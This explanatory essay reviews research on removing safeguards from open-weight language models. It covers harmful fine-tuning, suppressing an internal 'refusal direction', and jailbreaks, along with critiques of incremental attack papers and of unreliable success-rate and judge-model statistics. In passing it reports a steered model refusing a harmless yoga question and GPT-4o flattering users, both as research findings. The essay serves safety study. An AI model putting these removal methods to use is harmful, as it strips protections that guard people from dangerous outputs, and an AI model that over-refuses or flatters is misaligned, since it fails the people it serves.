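# Papers that remove safeguards from open-weight AI models: what they add, and what they may crowd out

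## What protects an open-weight model, and how can that protection be removed?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone may download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers usually train such models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help making a weapon, but since 2023 many papers have shown that anyone who has the weights can undo that training. Some of these papers described a previously unreported weakness, while others present a higher-scoring version of a known method. Still others try to build safeguards that survive attempts to remove them, or test whether such safeguards work. It is hard to judge how much the later attack papers add to the earlier ones, and whether they draw effort away from building and testing safeguards, without some background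 on how these models are made and who can change them.

Developers of open-weight models usually publish the weights but not the training data or training code, though people often call these models "open source". Outsiders can therefore change the finished model but cannot reconstruct how it was trained.

### Refusing and not knowing

A language model is a large network of simple processing units, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. Training gradually adjusts these numbers to improve the network's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts guided, divides training into stages. During pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model",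 which has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to refuse requests.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also reward the answers human raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bengio and colleagues call this feedback a flawed proxy for good behaviour because raters make mistakes and disagree.

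Refusal training does not remove the knowledge a model gained in pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that this knowledge is very hard to remove with later training. A model that has read a large amount of virology and then learned to refuse questions about dangerous viruses still knows the virology, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals.

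Alternatively, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, states that nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never had. An attacker would have to teach the capability from the beginning, and would need the material to do so. The best-known test of this approach, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), reported that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of small adjustments to the weights.

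A model's lack of dangerous knowledge is a limited safeguard, though. Casper and colleagues point out that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them if someone gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.

The distinction between refusing and not knowing is also less clear in practice. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which train a finished model further to make it forget a subject. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide the knowledge without removing it. A model that cannot reach the knowledge gives the same unhelpful answer as one that has lost it, and the difference appears only when someone starts to alter the weights.

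### Why filters and monitoring do not carry over

Companies that host their own models use other safeguards besides refusal training. Separate software may screen a user's question before the model receives it and screen the answer before the user sees it. The company can also check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse, and close accounts.

These protections work because the company runs the computers. A filter is a separate program, so anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it. Casper and colleagues think it is still valuable for developers to publish a good filter with their weights, since a business that wants a well-behaved product will use it. But the filter won't stop someone who wants a harmful answer, because disabling it is, in their word, "trivial". The developer also can't see what happens on another person's machine, so it can't monitor use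 or close an account. Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are released.

Several companies let customers fine-tune hosted models through an online interface, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override safeguards this way too. But the company can inspect the training data and withdraw the service.

A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up the ability to withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same for users of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face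 when they wrote. A hosting site can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but copies on private disks and other sites remain. The developer also cannot force a repair on users, because each user decides whether to install the new version.

### Three ways in which safeguards fail

The first way to remove safeguards is to train the released model further. In "harmful fine-tuning", someone trains it on examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, which weakens or removes its tendency to refuse. Ordinary fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also weaken safeguards unintentionally.

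An attacker can change the model's internals without further training in the usual sense. They can edit or remove some of the weights, or interfere with the activity inside the network while it runs, so that the computation no longer leads to a refusal.

Manipulated inputs, commonly called jailbreaks, do not change the model. The attacker words or disguises a request so that the model answers it instead of declining.

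Jailbreaks threaten both hosted and downloadable models. Further training and internal changes, which researchers together call "tampering", are mainly available to people who have the weights, so they account for most of what is distinctive about open-weight safety. Unlike a jailbreak, which has to work again each time, tampering lasts, and the person who did it can upload the altered model for others.

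Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors who can match a model developer. The least skilled do not need to remove safeguards themselves, because someone more able can do it once and re-upload the modified model. According to Casper and colleagues, there are thousands of open-weight text models that were fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The largest models are a partial exception, because running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore see the risk from those models as concentrated among well-resourced actors.

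### The defender moves first, and once

Attackers and defenders of hosted AI models keep responding to each other, as they do elsewhere in security. An attacker finds a jailbreak, the company trains against it or adjusts a filter, and the attacker looks for another. Bengio and colleagues call this a game of "cat and mouse".

The developer of an open-weight model chooses its data, training and safeguards and tests the result before publishing the weights. Attackers can then study the model, choose a removal method that suits it, and fail any number of times in private. They can also wait for new methods, because one invented two years after release works just as well on the old weights as one that existed at the time. The developer can change the safeguards only in its next model, and the old one remains in circulation.

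Because of this order of moves, a safeguard has to hold against the best attack anyone will attempt, with as much effort as they are willing to spend. Casper and colleagues believe that no safeguard can do so outright, because a determined party can undo any of them with enough fine-tuning on enough data. The realistic aim, they conclude, is to make removal burdensome. Durability, meaning how much further training or other alteration a safeguard withstands, is therefore a matter of degree.

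The effort needed to remove safeguards is also hard to measure. Researchers count training steps, amounts of text, computing power or money, and these do not convert easily into one another. A figure such as "10,000 steps" may make removal sound harder than it is. Casper and colleagues observe that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they consider it unclear whether the difficulty of obtaining suitable training data is a meaningful further obstacle.

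The defender has one large advantage, its budget. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and few attackers could repeat that work. A safeguard uses this advantage if removing it requires the attacker to redo a substantial part of pretraining. Refusal training does not, because it is a light, fairly inexpensive layer that a small amount of further training can reverse. This is the main reason designers of resistant safeguards have become interested in what a model learns during pretraining.

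Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can also privately fine-tune the model for harm and measure how dangerous the result is. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that the harmful versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. A developer can also delay publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages: selected security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered wider access through a hosted service, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the document, so this is the company's own account. Staged release gives a developer more information before it publishes the weights, but publication is still irreversible.

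### What a safeguard-removal paper contains

Most papers that report a new way around a safeguard have much the same parts, whether the method is a jailbreak or tampering.

Researchers start with a model that already has refusal training, typically a small one from the Llama or Qwen family. A small model has about 8 billion weights, while the largest open models have hundreds of billions or more. Researchers choose small models largely for convenience. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that also runs its own comparisons, did all its experiments on two gaming graphics cards, which it describes as typical of the hardware researchers have. It selected models that could go through the whole sequence of attack and defence on those cards. Popularity also matters. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) used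 an 8-billion-weight Llama for a case study because many people use it and the software around it works well.

Then the researchers need harmful requests, which they usually take from a public collection. Beyer and colleagues found that the common collections hold only about 100 to 500 requests. Many papers use a subset, sometimes as few as 40 or 50, to save computing time or to drop poorly written requests. The requests are mostly short, in English, and limited to a single question.

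The researchers put the requests to the model before and after the attack, then determine which answers are harmful. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so some earlier work searched them for set phrases, which is quick but crude. Researchers now usually have a second language model, the judge model, decide whether each answer is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the judge marks as answered harmfully. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that papers on fine-tuning often report the same quantity under another name, such as "harmful score". Papers also compute it in slightly different ways.

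Papers on tampering normally also check that the altered model still works, since a model that answers everything with nonsense no longer refuses but is useless. They test it on the task it was fine-tuned for or on general questions.

The last step is to compare the new attack with earlier ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a paper uses 200 requests. The unmodified model answers 6 of them, the best earlier method raises that to 164, and the new method raises it to 180. The paper then reports a success rate of 90 per cent against 82, and presents the eight-point difference as its main result. The comparison is fair only if both methods are tested on the same model, with the same requests and the same judge. Beyer and colleagues say that hardly any two papers share all three, so researchers often have to rebuild and rerun the older methods themselves, at considerable expense. Papers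 that propose a defence use the same kind of test, but for them a lower success rate is better.

The judge is a weak point, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judge models often do little better than chance under the conditions of such tests. Using a small model also limits what the tests can show. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them widens as models grow. A high success rate on a model with 8 billion weights can show that a method defeats refusals, but the harm that a stripped model could do depends far more on what the model already knew.

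## What did the first safeguard-removal papers discover, and what have later variants added?

In October 2023, three research groups reported that a small amount of further training makes well-known chat models stop refusing harmful requests. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained eight open-weight models from five organisations, including Meta, on 100 harmful questions with answers. The training took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Afterwards the models answered harmful requests and still handled ordinary questions well.

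Yang and colleagues tested the altered models on 200 sensitive questions from three kinds of harm that they had left out of the training set, and the models answered those too. The training examples were single questions in English, but the change carried over to longer conversations and to French and Chinese. Training on 100 examples removed a safeguard that, by the paper's estimate, had taken about 100,000 to build. Refusal looked like one shared behaviour, because removing a separately learned refusal for each kind of harm should have taken examples of each kind. Nobody yet knew how the network produced that behaviour.

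Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, made it answer nearly any harmful request. They measured this with 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm.

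Qi and colleagues then tried milder training data. A second small set, with nothing overtly toxic in it, had much the same effect, so a company that scans its customers' training data for harmful content can miss an attack. Harmless training sets, of the kind developers use to make a model more helpful, also weakened refusals, though less. They suggested two possible reasons. New training may overwrite old training, or helpfulness and harmlessness may pull a model in opposite directions. The harmless-data result is probably the most original in the three papers, because it means that safeguards can fail without an attacker. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that turns a model into a tutor for high-school students and doesn't notice that it now gives harmful answers.

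The third paper, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), removed the safeguards from the largest Llama 2, which Yang and colleagues had left for later because their hardware could not handle it. Lermen and colleagues used one graphics processor and spent less than $200. The original 70-billion-weight model refused 744 of their 783 harmful requests and the altered one refused 5, while its scores on two general tests rose by a hundredth. This repeated a known result on another model, and they credited both earlier papers. But the outcome was not obvious beforehand, because Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it, and Meta had invested heavily in its safety training. Lermen and colleagues withheld the altered weights, the training data and the exact method. They also urged developers to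 test for this risk before releasing weights, but Casper and colleagues later found that hardly any frontier developer has reported doing so.

After these papers, another demonstration that fine-tuning removes a chat model's refusals was unlikely to surprise anybody, but the attack could still be made cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) compared three existing methods on Llama 3 and reported that the computing time for removing safety training had fallen from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. This is useful for developers to know, since published weights stay the same while attacks on them get cheaper. But it is not a new weakness, and the cost was already so low that $200 would have deterred few people who could do serious harm with a language model.

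### Refusal and a single direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how models represent refusal internally in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. At each point as a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which gives a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. A "direction" is a line through that space. Researchers had already found that movement along certain directions corresponds to recognisable features of a text, such as its topic or sentiment. Arditi and colleagues compared the internal states produced by harmful and harmless requests, and for each model found one direction that seemed to separate them.

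When they suppressed the direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered most of them. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. This second result matters as much as the first, because crude damage to a network might stop it refusing but would not make it refuse a question about yoga. The pattern held in 13 models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

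Suppressing the direction was also a new way to remove a safeguard that required no harmful answers to train on and no training in the usual sense. Arditi and colleagues thought this "marginally lowers the bar" for attackers, who could already use fine-tuning, but did not think it changed the overall risk of releasing weights. By their own account, the paper's main contribution was the explanation.

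Arditi and colleagues called their paper an "existence proof" that such a direction can be found, and warned that its meaning was unclear because it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Others had already found small parts of a network whose removal weakened its safety, and Zou and colleagues had identified an internal representation of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues then showed that one direction was enough to switch refusal off or on in many models. Much of the later research tries to work out what that direction is and whether it is the only one.

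### Two tests of whether a paper adds something

By 2025 some researchers had become impatient with the field. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Javier Rando, who studies AI security, compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which research groups competed for years for slightly higher scores. He asks researchers to decide before they start whether they are looking for a new vulnerability that helps explain how model security fails, or for a better attack on a known one. He considers the second not very interesting academically.

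Rando's favourite comparison is the buffer overflow, an old software flaw in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who controls it may take over the program. After the article *Smashing The Stack for Fun and Profit* made the technique famous, the contributions that mattered were new ways to exploit the flaw, such as reusing code already in memory, and defences, such as placing a known value in memory that reveals an overflow if it changes. Researchers did not, Rando writes, produce hundreds of papers that each showed one more overflow.

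The comparison is good but imperfect. Attackers turned to reusing existing code largely because defenders had begun to stop programs from running injected code. By contrast, attackers of open-weight models had little need for new methods for several years, because plain fine-tuning kept working, and this may be one reason so many papers look alike.

The version of Rando's post on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a leading machine-learning conference, has more specific criteria. A good attack paper breaks a model or defence that somebody claimed was robust, or opens a new threat model, meaning a new account of who the attacker is and what they can do, for example because a new kind of product has appeared. Another fictional scenario or another way of encoding a request does not qualify. Showing that a small change to an attack gets past a patch also adds little, because researchers already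 know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. Rando is writing about jailbreaks, mostly on models that refuse and are not altered, so applying his criteria to tampering stretches them slightly. He lists interventions on a model's internal states, the family that Arditi and colleagues' work belongs to, among the recent vulnerabilities that were new.

The second test came a year later and concerns a paper's purpose instead of its novelty. The conference paper *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2026) accepts at least two good reasons for a paper on attacks. Such a paper can demonstrate a real-world vulnerability or advance scientific understanding. Rando and colleagues want each paper to state its reason and reviewers to judge it by that reason. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr are both known for breaking defences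 that others had thought sound.

A demonstration of a real vulnerability can be rough, and its definition of harm can be vague, as long as the possible harm is clear and immediate. A paper that aims at understanding should instead choose a narrow, exactly defined problem on which people can measure progress, as in earlier research on image classifiers, where everyone agreed to study changes to an image below a fixed size. For open-weight models, the nearest equivalent would be a fixed budget of hostile training, though, as with the step counts in *Deep Ignorance*, it is hard to say what a given budget represents in practice.

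Rando and colleagues report an objection to this, which is that the field may have moved from toy problems to the real one, in which an attacker may do anything, rather than lost its rigour. That is a fair defence of work in the first category, but not of a paper that reports a score a few points higher on a standard set of requests. Such a paper neither demonstrates a new danger nor isolates a well-defined question.

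The two tests can give different results, because a paper may reveal no new vulnerability and still teach readers a good deal about how models work. Research on the structure of refusal since 2024 is the clearest example.

### One direction or several?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation method to find a refusal direction, rather than reading it off a model's internal states. The resulting attack was about as strong as the older one or somewhat stronger, depending on how they applied it, and it did less damage to the model's other behaviour. On a test of truthfulness, it reduced the usual loss of accuracy by 40 per cent on average. Rando's complaint would have applied if the paper had reported only this incremental improvement.

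They then used the same search to check whether the direction was unique, and it was not. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found a cone-shaped region of the space, with up to five dimensions, in which any direction controls refusal. Larger Qwen models seemed to have room for more dimensions than smaller ones.

This left open whether they had found several mechanisms or several views of the same one. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing one direction could weaken another at right angles to it in later layers, because the network mixes them as it computes. They therefore set a stricter condition for independence, that suppressing either direction must leave the other's presence unchanged in every layer they measured. Several refusal directions met it. In a small Gemma model, suppressing more of these directions together removed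 more refusals, which suggests they are not all the same mechanism. To check that the model uses such a direction when it reads ordinary input, they designed text to reduce one of the new directions. With that text, the model answered harmful requests 36 per cent of the time, about as often as when they suppressed the direction inside the network.

There is reason for some caution. Each further direction the researchers found worked less well than the one before, and they tuned all of them towards the same target answers, which may have hidden other kinds of mechanism. They acknowledge that undiscovered regions may also control refusal.

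Later work took up Arditi and colleagues' worry about what the refusal direction means. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that a model's internal states group by whether a request is harmful when measured at the end of the request, and by whether the model will refuse it when measured at the formatting markers just after. The two groupings do not always match. In a task that the researchers designed to tell harmfulness and refusal apart, pushing the model along the harmfulness direction and along the refusal direction had opposite effects. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark that also reviews this literature, notes that a jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A company that hosts its model might build a monitor on that remaining signal, but the finding is less useful for a downloaded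 model.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, widened the question to refusals unrelated to danger, in which models decline requests that are incomplete, exceed their abilities or treat them as human. They compared 11 categories of refusal, six of them about safety or content policy, and found clearly different directions. Most pairs had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles), and a few came close to 0. When they suppressed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, but the models still declined about 30 to 50 per cent of the three kinds of request described above.

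However, strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The models refused more, and they refused harmless requests as readily as harmful ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how they refused, which ranged from citing policy to asking for missing details. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a complicated internal structure but can be controlled in one simple way. They caution that their interventions test whether a direction is relevant to refusal and do not establish that it causes refusal. The earlier papers would have benefited from the same caution.

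Follow-up work has changed the scientific understanding of refusal. As of 2026, the better account is that several mechanisms in a model can each produce a refusal, and that a separate representation of harm feeds into them. In 2024, it was reasonable to believe that each model had only one such mechanism. Safeguard designers can learn from this that protecting a single direction will not be enough, but people who want to remove safeguards learn rather little, since suppressing one direction already worked in 2024.

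### Other variants, and how they fare

Most of the other follow-ups extend a known finding to a new setting. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) extends Arditi and colleagues' English-language result to other languages. A refusal direction shared across languages would explain why Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that English-only training also removed refusals in French and Chinese.

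*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) shows that an attacker can select, from an ordinary harmless dataset, the examples that most damage a model's safety when used for fine-tuning. This could get around fine-tuning services that reject harmful training data. Qi and colleagues had already reported that harmless data weakens refusals and that data without overt harm can get past a filter, and the later paper combines these findings into a deliberate attack. The attack matters to companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need to disguise the training data, so the paper changes almost nothing for open-weight models.

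Two papers focus more on measurement than on attack. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews findings since 2023, including that a small share of harmful examples in an otherwise harmless training set lowers safety, and that training a model to reason at greater length can increase safety and privacy risks. It adds that fine-tuning, already reported to lower safety, also makes the results of safety tests less consistent. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of open-weight models, using several ways of suppressing refusal and 972 harmful requests held back for the final test. It finds that refusal had not become uniformly harder to remove. Small differences between the pairs mean little, because the paper ran one of the methods only once on each model and nobody had checked its judge model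 against human readers on altered models.

Finally, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the refusal direction to measure how close a model's internal state comes to refusal on questions from a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. It measures this both when the questions have lettered options and when they are open-ended. The title's claim that having to answer with a letter suppresses refusal matters to anyone who uses such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

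The table sets these papers against the two tests. "Vulnerability" and "understanding" refer to the two reasons that Rando, Zhang and colleagues accept.

| Paper | Main claim | What was new | New weakness, or a known one? | Which reason? | What a reader learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) | Several independent directions control refusal | A mechanism, and a slightly better attack | Known | Understanding | Protecting one direction leaves others exposed |
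| *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) | Models represent harm and refusal separately | A mechanism | Known | Understanding | A signal of harm can outlast the refusal |
| Joad and colleagues (2026) | Kinds of refusal differ inside the model but share one control | A mechanism | Known | Understanding | Why a simple intervention works on a complicated behaviour |
| *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) | The refusal direction holds across languages | Other languages | Known | Understanding, modestly | Safety training in different languages shares a weak point |
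| *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) | Selected harmless data can break safety | A threat model: services that screen training data | Partly new, for hosted models | Vulnerability | Screening out harmful examples is not enough |
| *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) | Fine-tuning also makes safety tests less consistent | A measurement problem | Known | Understanding | One safety score after fine-tuning may mislead |
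| *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) | Removal is not uniformly harder on newer releases | Other models, compared in pairs | Known | Vulnerability | Newer safety training has not reliably closed the gap |
| *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) | Multiple-choice format suppresses refusal | A new use for a known mechanism | Arguably a small new one | Understanding | The format of a test can change whether a model refuses |

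Judging these papers by Rando's question alone would be too harsh. Almost every paper in the table exploits or examines a weakness that researchers had described by 2024, yet several are worth reading. His question works better on papers whose only purpose is a stronger attack. The eight papers are not a random sample, and a random one would probably contain more of the small improvements that Rando describes, whose figures have statistical problems of their own. The table also has no papers that break a defence claimed to be robust. Such papers pass both tests most easily, and they belong with the independent tests of safeguards.

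At least four of the eight papers extract the refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues did in 2024, or use that method as their point of comparison. Rando noticed a similar pattern with jailbreaks, where researchers testing a model's robustness still use the original version of GCG, a well-known automated attack, and ignore its many slightly better successors. If the people best placed to benefit from an improvement don't adopt it, they probably learned little from it. The evidence is less one-sided for refusal directions, because *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares newer variants with the original. Variants are useful there because a study of whether newer models resist safeguard removal should try the strongest methods available, but one careful comparison every year or so would be as useful for this as dozens of separate papers.

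### Replies to Rando

Rando collected responses to his argument and added them to the ICLR Blogposts version. One response is that researchers can't easily judge the impact of their own work in advance, and are likely to think theirs is the jailbreak paper worth writing. Rando agrees with much of this. He suggests consulting colleagues and outside reviewers while a project is still an idea, and thinks the exercise is useful even when people do it imperfectly.

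The founding papers partly support the reply that a project's importance is hard to predict. Anyone judging Arditi and colleagues' project by its practical effect would have rated it low, as they more or less did themselves, yet it started a line of research. Lermen and colleagues' paper would have looked like a repetition. But both projects could have been justified without predicting their impact. Arditi and colleagues set out to understand how refusal works in one small Llama model, and could have given that as their reason from the start. Lermen and colleagues could have said that nobody knew whether the safeguards on the strongest open-weight model would withstand removal. Similarly, a researcher about to try a thirtieth fictional scenario on a model whose safeguards failed against the first 29 can tell in advance that there is little reason to expect a surprise. The reply is a good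 objection to ranking projects by expected importance, but a much weaker one to asking what a project is for and whether its result could be surprising.

Another response is that incremental work has value because it draws people in, and a larger community with more shared knowledge may eventually produce breakthroughs. Rando also largely agrees with this, and only wants people to work, where possible, on problems where their effort would make more difference. The post has no figures on either side, such as what people who wrote incremental attack papers went on to do.

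The founding papers give a little evidence that newcomers can learn by working on attacks and produce work that matters. Arditi and colleagues began their work in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research and continued it in ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, two programmes that train newcomers to AI safety research. Arditi gave his affiliation as "Independent". Lermen and colleagues thanked the staff and scholars of the second programme, and Lermen listed himself as unaffiliated. Neither group was refining a known method, so their example supports training people on safeguard removal but not on small improvements to it.

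A trainee could learn many of the same skills by testing a claimed defence, since that also involves altering a model, running baselines and choosing a judge. But a weak test makes a defence look stronger than it is. Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe how easily evaluations of fine-tuning-resistant models go wrong, because there are so many settings to get right. A beginner who fails to break a defence may not have tried hard enough. Reproducing a known attack is therefore a sensible first exercise, much as repeating old experiments is for chemistry students, but its training value doesn't explain why it should become a conference paper.

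The last response Rando reports is that the field might be making progress, since deployed systems have become harder to break. He agrees that they have, but credits most of the improvement to protections around closed models, such as extra components that outsiders can't inspect. Open-weight models have no such protection once someone downloads them, so the response barely applies to them. The closest thing to a direct check is *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, which compared older and newer releases and found no uniform improvement.

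## Does a higher attack success rate show that something has been learned?

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* used attack success rates to judge whether safeguards had improved, and nearly every paper on removing or bypassing safeguards relies on the same measure. When the rate rises, the new method may be better, but the test may also have included too few requests to tell, or the judge model may have counted harmless answers as harmful. Sometimes the new method had more tries than the old one.

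### Ninety successes against ninety-five

Suppose, with invented figures, that an old attack succeeds on 90 of 100 harmful requests and a new one succeeds on 95 of another 100. If the researchers repeated the test with fresh requests of the same kind, the five-point gap would come out somewhat differently. The standard error measures how much it typically varies:

√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 100 + 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points.

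A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed gap, so it runs from roughly −2 to +12 points. The new attack could be much better than the old one or slightly worse.

A larger test would settle the matter. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance (called 80 per cent power) of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. These two choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 on the normal curve, and the number of requests needed for each attack is about

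(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430.

Even the largest of the common collections barely holds that many.

The calculation assumes that each attack is tested on its own random sample, and one sample may happen to be easier than the other. Running both attacks on the same requests removes this problem. Requests on which both succeed or both fail don't show which attack is better, so a paired test counts only those on which they differ. In the case most favourable to the new attack, it succeeds on the same 90 requests as the old one and on five more. If the two attacks were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all five would fall the same way about 6 per cent of the time (2 × ½⁵), so even this result just misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. Reaching 80 per cent power would take about 160 requests in this favourable case, and about 280 if the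 old attack alone succeeded on 2 per cent of requests.

These figures count every request as a separate piece of evidence, which overstates the evidence. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found 24 requests about bombs in AdvBench, a widely used collection. An attack that works on one of them will probably work on most of the others.

Beyer and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests and the 95 per cent interval for its true success rate runs from 42 to 58 per cent. They also re-examined a 2024 defence paper by Guan and colleagues, a well-funded team at a frontier laboratory, and found that some key results would have been inconclusive on public request sets alone. Papers rarely report this uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) summarises a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on AI benchmarks of all kinds,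 which found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Small tests are still useful when the effect is large, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge. They are inexpensive and let university researchers try out ideas quickly. Lermen and colleagues removed nearly every refusal, and a test on 50 requests would have shown much the same thing. This objection therefore matters little for the founding papers and mainly affects later ones that report improvements of a few percentage points.

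### What the judge counts as a success

Rando and colleagues point out that many judging set-ups treat any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. An attack then counts as successful when the model misunderstands the question and rambles about something else.

The problem comes from the definition, so a more accurate judge would not solve it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers could define an undesirable answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety. Defining it as any answer that isn't a refusal is much closer to the real concern, but such an answer can still be harmless.

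The choice of requests also matters, because models answer some of them without any attack. Chu and colleagues put 160 forbidden questions to nine models, and plain asking succeeded 42 per cent of the time on average. It succeeded 3 per cent of the time for questions about illegal activities but 86 per cent for political activities, which the companies' usage policies restrict. Four of the 17 attacks they tested did worse on average than plain asking. On Llama 3.1, the average attack succeeded 26 per cent of the time and plain asking 39 per cent, possibly because the model had learned to recognise the attacks. If a paper reports a success rate of 30 per cent without the rate for plain asking, its attack could therefore have done worse than plain asking.

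A model can also comply with a request and give a useless answer. Earlier studies reviewed in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a large share of the answers counted as successful jailbreaks were made up or of no practical use, and that some models give answers that sound harmful but are deliberately wrong. Most research groups lack the expertise to check for this. Rando and colleagues note that even human readers, unless they are experts, struggle to tell whether instructions for a weapon would lead to a working design.

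*A Coin Flip for Safety* did not make that check either. Its researchers and hired annotators labelled 6,642 answers from four open-weight models under several attacks, on a scale from refusal to full compliance. They counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its facts were wrong or its code would not run. Judges scored near chance against these labels, so they often fail to recognise even compliance, which is easier to recognise than danger.

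That result needs a qualification, because the researchers saved labour by labelling only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. They then balanced the harmful and harmless cases for the main comparison. This leaves out the many plain refusals, which judges probably classify well. However, an attack success rate is a count of flagged answers, so only errors among those answers can inflate it.

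The researchers correct for this by multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. Precision varies between attacks, so the correction can change their ranking as well as lower their scores. In a made-up example, an attack with a reported rate of 80 per cent and a precision of 75 per cent really succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while one with a reported rate of 90 per cent and a precision of 60 per cent succeeds only 54 per cent of the time.

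Judges also make different errors on different models, which complicates research on tampering. Developers validate a judge on answers from certain models, and an altered model may write differently. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on more than five million answers. The attack success rates measured with the two judges differed by up to 25 per cent for particular attacks and by up to 24 per cent for particular models. The size of the gap varied even among four models derived from the same 7-billion-weight Mistral model, so further training alone can change how a judge scores a model's output. Some of the difference a researcher measures between a model before and after tampering may come from that change in scoring.

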